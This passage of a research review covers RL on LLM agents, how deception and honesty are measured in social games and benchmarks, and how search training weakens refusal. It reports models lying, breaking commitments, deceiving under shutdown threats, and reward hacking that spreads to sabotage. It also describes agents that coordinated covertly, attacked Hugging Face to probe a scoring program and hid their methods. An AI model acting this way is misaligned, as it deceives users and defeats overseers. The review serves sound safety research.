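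Combining both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses ($p = 0.04$). This is better evidence that training helped with search in general, although it comes from pooling the groups after seeing the results. It does not support the claim that the expansion is specific to dependent steps, because the comparison questions also had 5 gains and 1 loss. In mathematics, the model trained by imitation gained five problems and lost none, although its training contained no mathematics, so a change of this size may mean little.

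Sixty-four attempts are also too few to establish that a model can't solve a question. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts with probability $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$. The original model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the five "new" questions.

Zhai and colleagues simulated repeated tests by redrawing 64 attempts per question at the observed success rate. The trained model's total on bridge questions fell from the reported 81 to an average of 77.2, with a 95% interval of 74 to 80. The simulation can lose questions that a model solved only once or twice but can't add any, so the fall shows that the model rarely solved many of the questions counted in its total. Its lead over the original model also shrank, from 4 questions to an average of 2.3.

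These results all come from one training run. At step 850 of 1,000, the trained model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the original model. Most of the reported gain therefore appeared in the last 150 steps, when the average reward showed no upward trend.

### What changed in the search agent

The researchers inspected the five bridge questions that only the trained model solved. In each case, the original model found the right first page but failed to use it, for example by rewording its first query or picking out the wrong name. The trained model wrote an almost identical first query, copied the right name from the result and searched for it.

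This fits Zhai and colleagues' finding that the original model predicted the queries in the trained model's successful rollouts better than the reasoning around them. They therefore attribute the improvement mainly to how the agent uses what it finds. An experiment that combined one model's searches with the other's answers was less conclusive, because the four combinations differed by at most two correct answers out of about 80.

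Reinforcement learning also preserved the variety of the model's searches. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the original model produced an average of 40 different sequences of queries, the model trained by reinforcement learning 46, and the model trained by imitation only 15. Extra attempts help little when a model repeats the same few searches, which probably explains much of imitation's poor result. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, imitation expanded a model's abilities, but that model learned from a stronger model's own reasoning. The demonstrations here followed a fixed template, with one transcript per question, so the two results don't conflict.

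Zhai and colleagues call the overall mechanism "reweighting". Training shifted probability towards strategies the original model already had and added few new ones. Yue and colleagues also describe training on single replies as reweighting, so Zhai and colleagues' claim that training teaches new capabilities is weaker than it sounds.

### When the agent has few turns

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four other tasks, none involving document search. The agents revised programs after seeing test results, called software tools, queried databases, and crossed the Frozen Lake maze. The trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts rose to 128. This held for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, and also on tasks in a computer terminal, so the evidence is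 broader than the single run by Zhai and colleagues.

The trained model's lead over the original depended on the turn budget. With a quarter of the usual turns, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO did slightly worse than the original on three of the four tasks and no better on the fourth. Some tool and maze tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both models failed many that were possible.

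Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix to make agents less dependent on long rollouts. For each training task, BudgetMix picks a random turn budget between 10% and 100% of the full budget and states it in the prompt. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. The rest of the training stays the same. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

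| Task and turn budget | Original | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming, full | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tools, quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Tools, full | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Databases, quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Databases, full | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Maze, quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| Maze, full | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |

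BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget and about 1 point at the full budget across both model sizes and three algorithms. Ordinary training therefore left room for improvement in short rollouts, probably because an agent that always has turns to spare is under little pressure to get things right the first time.

### Better recovery without better single actions

Zhu and colleagues also compared individual actions. They took situations from the middle of rollouts, half from the original model and half from the trained one, and had each model write 16 possible next actions for every situation. In the maze, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In programming, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed.

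The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the maze situations. During training on the programming task, the reward for complete rollouts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10. The programming score may undervalue some useful actions, such as submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail, but this can't explain the maze result. With BudgetMix, the quality of single actions stayed stable or improved slightly.

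After an error, the pattern reversed, and the trained model chose the better next action in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of maze situations. When both models continued from the same error, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the mazes, while the original completed 22.9% and 38.6%.

The researchers created these errors artificially. In the maze, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In programming, a smaller model altered the code so that it passed fewer tests. Recovering from someone else's mistake may be easier or harder than recovering from one's own, but the result also held for 191 failed tool calls that the two models had made themselves. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them with its next action, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

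### How unlikely the original finds a whole rollout

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether the original model could have produced the trained model's behaviour. For an action made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, they computed its surprisal under the original model:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_{\text{original}}(w_j \mid \text{all earlier text}).$$

On the terminal tasks, the average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original model's own. The difference of 1.95 means that the original model assigns a typical action of the trained model about one-seventh the probability of one of its own, which is a small gap for a piece of text. Over ten actions, though, the same difference would compound to a factor of about 300 million.

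Zhu and colleagues then compared complete rollouts. For each reply, they divided the trained model's probability by the original model's and took the logarithm, then added up these values over the whole rollout. The total averaged 228 for the trained model's successful rollouts and 26 for the original's. A large gap remained when they matched rollouts of similar length. They suggest that training makes the model better at combining ordinary actions into long successful sequences.

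These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A retrained model normally gives its own text a higher probability than the original model does, even if training has changed only its phrasing. A plan can also be worded in many ways, so the original model may give one exact transcript a very low probability and still carry out the same plan often. The success rates after errors are better evidence of what the agent can do.

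### How small improvements add up over a chain

Treating a task as a chain of steps makes it easier to reconcile the results for single replies and for agents. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right half the time completes the task with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. At 80% per step, the probability is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

The weaker agent has a 6% chance of completing the chain at least once in 64 attempts, while the stronger agent is almost certain to do so. A researcher would probably record the task as newly solvable. But the weaker agent would have a 62% chance of completing it at least once in 1,000 attempts. In a two-step chain, the weaker agent succeeds in 25% of attempts and the stronger agent in 64%, so both are almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. The same improvement per step can therefore look like better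 reliability on a short task and a new ability on a long one.

Better recovery can produce that improvement without better first actions. Suppose both agents get each step right half the time on the first try. The original can't correct a failed step, while the trained agent can spend one more turn on it and then succeeds 60% of the time. The trained agent's overall chance per step is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8.$$

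The trained model needs spare turns to use this advantage. With exactly ten turns, it has no room for corrections and completes the chain 0.1% of the time, the same rate as the original model. With two extra turns it succeeds 2.3% of the time, and with enough turns to retry every step it succeeds 11% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern Zhu and colleagues found, including a lead that disappears when turns are scarce.

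### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for training or prompting that makes a model use an ability it already had. Most of the evidence fits this description at the level of single steps. The original model might have written the same queries as the trained search agent, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained took individual actions that were no better than before training. These experiments include no clear case of a step that the original model could not have taken.

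Whether the original model can already produce a whole sequence depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so the capability boundary is of little use if taken literally. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even tokens drawn at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If the original model completes a sequence once in 1,000 attempts, whether that sequence is within its ability is partly a matter of definition.

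The practical benefit of making a model more reliable, without giving it a new ability, depends on whether the user can recognise a success and try again. A programmer with a good set of tests can run the original model 1,000 times and keep the program that passes. Someone with a research question has no stored answer to compare with, so one correct answer among 64 is little use unless they can pick it out. A Werewolf player gets one chance to answer an accusation, so better reliability is nearly all that matters.

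None of these studies tested a hidden-role game, where counting wins over many attempts would reveal little. An untrained model that wins 25% of its games as a villager will almost certainly win at least one of 64, perhaps through other players' mistakes. A more useful test would replay the same point in a discussion many times with the trained and untrained models and count how often each uses a particular strategy, such as inventing an alibi. Without such counts, claims that a strategy first appeared during training remain uncertain. It is also uncertain whether the gains in mathematics after training on games reflect a new ability, because average accuracy can't show whether the model solves problems it couldn't solve before.

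### What a sound test needs

For a fair comparison, researchers should give the original and trained models the same tools, turn budgets and number of attempts. They should also test the original with worked examples in its prompt, so that a failure to follow the format doesn't count as a lack of ability. Yue and colleagues left such examples out to keep the prompts identical, and the original still caught up with the trained model. Researchers should also vary the randomness of sampling, because training often makes a model's output less varied. Zhai and colleagues used one setting throughout and list testing others among the most important checks still to run.

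If a model fails all 64 attempts at a question, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 straight failures, the upper limit is 0.3%. Running 1,000 attempts on every question takes a lot of compute, but researchers only need to do it for the questions where performance seems to have changed. Retesting five questions 1,000 times each takes 5,000 rollouts per model, fewer than the 6,400 that Zhai and colleagues used for one model on one type of question at one turn budget. Both the original and the trained model need fresh attempts, because selecting questions that the original failed by chance would make a later test look like progress even if the trained model had gained no new ability.

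More test questions would also help. With 300 bridge questions and the same proportions, the trained model would have gained 15 correct answers and lost 3, and the sign test would give a $p$ of about 0.008. Several training runs are just as important, because a large set of questions can only show that one trained model differs from the original. A control on unrelated tasks, like the mathematics problems, shows how many answers switch between right and wrong for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

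Finally, a correct answer doesn't show how the agent found it. The original model answered most bridge questions with a single search, so a test of multi-step searching has to check that the agent found both pieces of evidence and used them. Testing with several limits on the number of turns shows whether the agent succeeds by making better first moves or by correcting its mistakes.

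## Testing for deception, in the game and outside it

Researchers need to measure three kinds of deception separately. The first is a lie that the role requires, such as a werewolf's claim to be a villager. The second is a lie that the role doesn't require, such as a villager's report of a sighting that never happened. This kind may still earn a reward, as invented evidence did for the Among Us crewmates. The third is deception outside the game, such as when a model trained on these games later hides a product's defects from a customer. Researchers also need to know how often the model lied before training.

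### Measuring lies inside a game

To count the lies that a role requires, researchers need to label every statement with its speaker's role and whether it is false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of Werewolf statements with both labels. It includes 1,673 statements by werewolves and Minions in which the judge found no falsehood, so players with something to hide don't lie every time they speak. The set has equal numbers of true and false statements from each side, so it doesn't show how often either side lies. Players on the villagers' side made the false statements only because the researchers told them to assert specific falsehoods.

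Judging whether a player is lying requires checking the facts, not just the player's style of speech. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers in 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 models. The werewolves used more language expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. In a separate test, six models sounded more certain when their prompt gave them a werewolf's identity but a villager's goal in speaking, so their language changed with the role even without an instruction to mislead. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, and they describe their findings as differences between roles, not as signs of lying.

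False statements by villagers are the better evidence of what a reward encourages, because the rules don't require them. Some will be mistakes. Wei and colleagues separated mistakes from lies by asking their trained prosecutors whether each fabricated claim was true.

Promises are easier to check, since software can compare what an agent announces with what it does next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six economic games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Let $p$ be the action in the plan, $m$ the action in the announcement and $a$ the final action. The agent breaks its commitment if $a \neq m$. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement already differed from the plan:

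$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } a \neq m \text{ and } m \neq p}{\text{number of cases with } a \neq m}.$$

In games with more than two possible actions, this formula also counts cases where the final action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, even though the researchers say they exclude such cases.

In the games with the most broken commitments, the premeditation rate was above 90%. But it was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss on everyone's behalf. There the model usually announced what it had planned and then did something else. The model also writes its plans on request, so they may not reflect how it chose its actions.

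A broken commitment isn't necessarily harmful. In one game, the players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. Agents running on Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of their commitments, mostly by announcing an expensive order and then choosing a cheap one. All five players ended up better off than if they had all ordered expensive meals. Researchers measuring harmful deception therefore have to record who gained from the broken commitments as well as how often they occurred.

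### Measuring honesty outside the game

To test honesty outside the game, a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a reason to lie, as the benchmark MASK does. The model first answers a neutral question, which shows what it believes. It then answers again under pressure to lie, and this answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts that belief. For example, a model may know that a product contains harmful substances but tell a customer that the product is healthy. An ordinary factual error does not count, because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

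Models that are better at deception in a game do not seem to score lower on MASK. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their win rates as imposters in a version of Among Us and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. It also compares different models, so it can't show how training on the game affects a single model's honesty.

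### How often models lie without training on the game

Ordinary commercial models often deceive other players, sometimes without being told to. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 agents running on gpt-5-mini into a game in which they share natural resources and can attack their neighbours. Each agent could announce whom it would attack on the next turn. 44% of the announcements turned out to be false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying.

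Most of the increase came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, which doubled from 17% of announcements without permission to 34% with it. At most 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. The remaining mismatches, roughly 26% of announcements without permission and 30% with it, were threats that agents didn't carry out. Some of these agents may have changed their minds honestly, for instance because the target had built up its forces. The 44% therefore measures mismatches between words and actions, and the rate of intended lies is probably lower.

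*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models in a game that assigns nobody a deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and an agent that enters the fourth loses points. One agent knows which room that is. It can earn the highest score either by keeping this to itself or by warning the others and agreeing with them on who goes where.

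The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, while the two Claude models usually suggested the dangerous room to someone else. The researchers placed only one run in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. If only such statements counted as deception, the overall rate might be close to zero, unless runs in the other categories also contained some.

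Deception also depended heavily on what the other agents knew. When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was dangerous, deception almost disappeared in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether models lie when their role calls for it. They gave each model the transcript of a political game in which the model was secretly the leader of the hidden side. The other players demanded to know its allegiance, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. A law in the game banned lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who broke it. All 38 models lied at least once.

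This result shows that a wide range of models can lie, but it doesn't measure how often they lie. The number of attempts varied from 2 to 30 per model. A model that lies 10% of the time has a $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$ chance of lying at least once in 30 attempts.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found milder deception in 1,100 games of Among Us between agents running on Llama 3.2. The agents deceived mainly through vague or hedged statements and rarely told outright falsehoods. They deceived more when under suspicion, but this was not reliably linked to winning.

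### Why the baseline has to match the test

These rates differ too much for researchers to borrow a baseline from another experiment. In Shi and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments when sharing a restaurant bill but 15.3% when the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%. The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the game. *Lying to Win* (2026) reports deception rates of 42% for Qwen-3-235B and 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash in a game of 20 Questions with a simulated threat of shutdown, and no deception by GPT-4o.

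Suppose a developer trains gpt-5-mini on the resource game and then finds that 60% of its announcements are false. That rate is 16 percentage points above the original model's baseline if the prompt doesn't mention lying, but 5 points below it if the prompt permits lying. The developer can attribute only this difference to training, and only if the original and trained models play the same game with the same prompts and opponents. Wei and colleagues met this condition when they counted their prosecutors' fabricated claims before and after training.

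The test also has to compare the same stage of the game before and after training. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every commitment in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in the second, after seeing the results, though its weights did not change between the rounds. A developer who compared the first round before training with the second round after it would see a large improvement in honesty even if training had no effect.

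The "untrained" model in these experiments has normally had extensive training from its developer, often including reinforcement learning. A baseline therefore shows what the model did before training on this game, but not where its tendency to deceive came from.

### Agents that learn by rewriting their instructions

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' (2026) *Evolving Deception*, an agent competes against another bidder for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them based on their public statements. Another copy of GPT-4o, which has access to the profiles, counts false claims.

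After a session, the agent reads why it may have lost, draws a conclusion in words, and rewrites its own instructions. The model's weights stay the same, whereas reinforcement learning would adjust them using many scored attempts.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, all six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any learning. Averaging over the models gives the following changes:

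| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

The agents won about six times as often after learning, but the share of sessions with a falsehood was already close to its maximum before learning. False claims appeared in more turns afterward, which may have helped. The agents may also have learned to present their bids better in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

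Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means a strategy that no rival can displace once everyone uses it. They did not test stability over time, because they let each agent revise its instructions only once, after a single session. Agents told to favour honesty could also win, and Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract. This is only weak evidence that honesty helps agents win, because by the paper's own definition these agents made more false claims per session than agents without such guidance, although the researchers interpret the same number as a sign of more elaborate rhetoric.

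### Agents that learn from labelled examples

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) did change the model weights. They simulated a simplified New York City in which 150 "Blue" agents try to reach their destinations and 100 "Red" agents try to persuade them to take routes past advertising billboards. The agents don't know which side the others are on, so a Blue agent has to decide whose directions to trust.

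All the agents started as Qwen3-4B and went through ten rounds of KTO, the method that Ye and colleagues used for Werewolf. After every simulation, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, expanded the transcripts into 3,600 desirable and 1,500 undesirable examples. The agents could therefore pick up habits from the larger model's writing, whereas in reinforcement learning on game results they would learn only from their own attempts and scores.

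The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the tenth round. Even in the safest round, the eighth, 70.7% passed at least one billboard. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 150, so each probably comes from a single simulation. If so, the rise in success is about twice the sampling error, before correcting for the researchers' choice of the best of ten rounds.

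In every round, Blue agents refused more than 90% of Red agents' immediate suggestions to go to a billboard. Most still ended up at one later, so a test that only checked whether an agent followed bad advice on its next move would have greatly overstated their safety. Judging manipulation from the transcripts didn't work well. Three language models rated how susceptible the agents were to it, and their ratings had a reliability score of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

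The paper's subtitle refers to emergent deception, but the Red agents' task was to mislead. The main measures also track where the Blue agents went, not how many false statements the Red agents made. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning to resist deception than about learning to deceive.

### Training on hidden-role games and testing honesty elsewhere

He, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to have run the only direct test of whether game training affects honesty outside the game, in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate stronger models' winning turns in three hidden-role games (Werewolf, Undercover and Insider), including turns played on the hidden side.

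The researchers then used GRPO with a reward for winning or losing and a small penalty for invalid output. The model controlled one player, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates and Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. Its win rate in the three games rose from 33% before training to 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. In three hidden-role games it had never practised, its win rate was 39% before training, 40% after imitation and 54% after reinforcement learning. These results are better than those Zhang and colleagues got with win-or-loss rewards, probably because the model was trained by imitation first, as Jiang and colleagues' model was.

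He and colleagues tested honesty outside the game with AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal negative information. The table compares the model after imitation with the same model after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. The first three rows show the percentage of the hidden players' messages that Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled as containing each kind of deception.

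| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| In games: accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 22% | 40% |
| In games: states a known falsehood | 13% | 7% |
| In games: tells a white lie | 10% | 3% |
| AI-LieDar: outright falsification | 47% | 31% |
| AI-LieDar: partial lie | 27% | 45% |

AI-LieDar has three categories: falsification, truth and partial lie, which means concealing something or avoiding a clear answer. If every conversation fits one of these, the model was truthful in 26% of conversations before reinforcement learning and 24% after it. He et al. found no statistically significant change in truthfulness, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed how the model deceived but not how often.

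The same shift happened inside the games. An accusation such as "I think Green is the werewolf" can mislead everyone, but nobody can prove that the speaker doesn't think so, whereas a false claim about how someone voted is easy to refute. The researchers suggest that the model learned to prefer deception that nobody could disprove from the game record, and that this preference carried over to the assistant conversations. If so, an honesty test that only looks for false statements would have shown an improvement.

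Imitation, by contrast, lowered outright falsification in AI-LieDar from 62% to 47%, even though some of the examples came from players who were hiding their roles. The researchers attribute this to the model learning general restraint, since it also stopped revealing secret words in the games.

The experiment can't show that deceptive roles caused the later shift. He and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same algorithm on games without hidden roles, so reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the answers more evasive. They also ran the honesty test after 240 steps, when the model was already overfitting and its win rate in the unfamiliar games had fallen from 54% to 45%. A stronger experiment would compare the honesty of three copies of the model, one trained only on hidden roles, one only on villager roles and one on a game without deception, over several training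 runs.

### How dishonesty can spread from narrow training

Supervised fine-tuning provides clearer evidence that narrow training can affect a model's honesty in general. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice. None of this data was about lying under pressure. They compared each resulting model with one trained on correct answers in the same subject.

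After training on wrong mathematics, the model scored 34.3% for honesty on MASK questions about facts, compared with 56.9% after training on correct mathematics. The scores were 38.0% after training on wrong medical advice and 55.1% after training on correct medical advice. On questions that pressed the model to spread disinformation, training on insecure code lowered honesty from 71.2% to 36.8%, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

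Results were less consistent on DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its beliefs and reasoning. Training on severely wrong medical advice raised the deception rate from the original model's 26.9% to 34.5%, while training on correct advice lowered it to 22.2%. Training on severely insecure code left the rate almost unchanged at 26.8%. When the researchers mixed a little bad medical advice into ordinary training data, the effect depended on the model. Making 1% of the data bad advice lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty on factual questions by about a quarter, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 8%.

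These experiments show that models can become dishonest through training that doesn't mention dishonesty, but not that learning to win Werewolf has the same effect. Hu and colleagues trained their models to imitate bad answers to people who wanted good ones, whereas everyone in a game of Werewolf expects some players to lie.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is closer to the question because it uses reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other situations. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable in the training instructions, the model still cheated, but its behaviour elsewhere stayed much closer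 to normal.

This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on whether the behaviour breaks a rule in that context. A werewolf's prompt already tells it to hide its identity, so lying there might spread less than the same lie told by an assistant. A villager has no such permission to invent evidence, so that behaviour might spread more. None of these studies has tested this prediction for social deduction games. He and colleagues trained the same model on both kinds of role, so their study can't settle it.

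### Training and steering towards honesty

Reinforcement learning can also reduce deception if the reward penalises it, as Wei and colleagues' reward did for dishonest tactics. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used multi-turn reinforcement learning to make dialogue less deceptive.

Other methods don't need a reward from the task. Casey and colleagues tried two of them on Qwen3.6-27B in the four-room game. One, called steering, adds a pattern associated with honesty to the model's internal activity while it runs. The other fine-tunes the model towards honest answers while disturbing its inputs to make the training harder. Steering reduced deception to 0%, and fine-tuning reduced it to 6%. With 49 runs per condition, the two methods differ by only three runs, which could easily be chance.

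Steering a model towards honesty also makes it worse at games where its role requires lying. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers steered only the imposters in Among Us towards honesty. The imposters' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one version of the method and to 20% with another. A developer who wants a model to bluff in a game but be honest with its users would need a method that responds to the context.

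Steering also depends on finding the right internal pattern. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B that an automatic labelling system had linked to deception, but the model kept lying about its allegiance. They could suppress talk of bananas with the same technique, so it worked for at least some topics.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the attack. A METR investigation published the same month found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had shared messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring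 program worked. According to Casey and colleagues, who cite METR, some agents also tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions.

This resembles reward hacking combined with concealment, and it happened outside any game that called for deception. But the incident can't show which part of the agents' training was responsible, or whether training was the main cause. The test required hacking skills, and the barriers between the agents failed. Each agent could read what the others had written, so their behaviour can't be counted as 700 independent decisions to attack. There was also no comparison group of agents without a particular stage of training. To test whether one stage was a cause, OpenAI would have to run copies of the model from before and after that stage many times in a sealed reconstruction of the test, and count how often each group attacked or hid its methods.

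## Testing whether a trained search agent still refuses harmful requests

Developers usually train a language model to decline or redirect harmful requests before anyone trains it to search. Search training can weaken this behaviour even though the training questions are harmless, much as training on wrong answers can make a model less honest in general. Researchers measuring this effect have to separate it from the effect of the search tool, because adding the tool can make harmful answers more common without any training.

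### Why a reward for correct answers can weaken refusal

If someone asks for help with money laundering, a model with safety training might decline and explain the legal penalties. With a search tool, it might look up those penalties. In both cases, the model replaces the request with a safer one. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, argue that search training teaches models to keep their queries close to the request instead. A query that closely follows the wording of a factual question often finds the answer, and a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the query is safe.

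Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive how such a reward should change a model. Let $p_0(s)$ be the original probability of responding in a certain way, $g(s)$ the chance that this earns the reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that best balances reward against penalty is

$$p(s) = \frac{p_0(s)\, e^{g(s)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model copies a question into its query half the time and rewords it half the time. If copying leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and rewording 40%, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the share of copied queries rises to 88%.

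No response to a harmful request earns a reward, so $g$ is the same for every response and the formula leaves the model's behaviour on that request unchanged. Cho and colleagues prove that safety also stays constant whenever it is statistically independent of success. They report that models trained on mathematics and programming remained as safe or became safer on five sets of harmful requests.

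However, the formula treats each request separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. A habit of copying questions into queries can therefore carry over from harmless requests to harmful ones. Mathematics training doesn't teach that habit, so its good results don't show that search training is safe.

### Separating the tool from the training

Giving a model access to search can lower its refusal rate even without further training. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without search and 68% when it could search Wikipedia. With web search, it refused 55% or 82% of them, depending on the agent software. Telling the model to consider safety raised all three refusal rates with search, but only to between 77% and 85%.

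In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) measured both effects by giving models three sets of harmful requests and having another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge the answers. The requests in WildTeaming use role-play and other tricks to get around refusal, while those in RRB and StrongREJECT are mostly direct. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

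| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Original model, may search | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
| Original model, always given results for the user's exact request | 44.3 | 51.0 | 87.3 |
| Search agent trained with PPO | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Search agent trained with GRPO | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

On StrongREJECT, the tool added 13 percentage points and PPO training added another 9. On RRB, training added only about 3 points, an increase that might not hold for a different sample of requests. Training affected a 3-billion-parameter model more, adding about 11 points on both sets.

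Zhan and colleagues say that adding search made harmful answers up to twice as common, but the effect varied widely between models. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate on StrongREJECT rose nearly sixfold, from 1.9% to 11.2%, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase.

The GRPO result is an exception to the claim that search training makes agents more harmful. Zhan and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05 with GRPO and 0.01 with PPO, so the GRPO agent may have stayed closer to the original model. Yang and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and found that GRPO made queries less safe than PPO did.

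Unsafe queries and harmful answers had a correlation of 0.75 across the agents Zhan and colleagues tested. This doesn't establish that the queries caused the answers, because an especially harmful request can produce both. When the researchers blocked unsafe queries, the PPO agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents instead reduced the rate to 35.2%.

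Other evidence also suggests that filtering documents isn't enough. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even web pages opposing or warning against a harmful act made models' answers an average of 25% more harmful than answers without retrieval. Answers were also more harmful when the model fetched a page with a tool than when the researchers pasted the same page into the prompt, with average scores of 2.66 and 2.47 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The researchers attribute the harmful content mainly to what the model already knew.

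### Rewarding safety and usefulness together

SafeSearch is also the name of the remedy that Zhan and colleagues propose. They mixed about 79,000 ordinary questions with about 12,000 harmful requests during training. The agent earned the usual reward for correct answers to the ordinary questions. For a harmful request, apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward was

$$R = 0.5\left[F + 0.01 \sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1} v_t\right].$$

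$F$ is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe, and otherwise it is a usefulness score from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, and a safe alternative that helps the user scores 3. The value $v_t$ is +1 if the agent's $t$-th query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe.

An agent that makes two safe queries and gives an answer with a usefulness score of 3 receives a reward of about 1.51. If its first query is unsafe, it receives about 1.49. Although this difference is small, removing the query term from the reward raised harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 0.2% to 5.8%. Each of several other weights tried for the term also gave safer answers than leaving it out.

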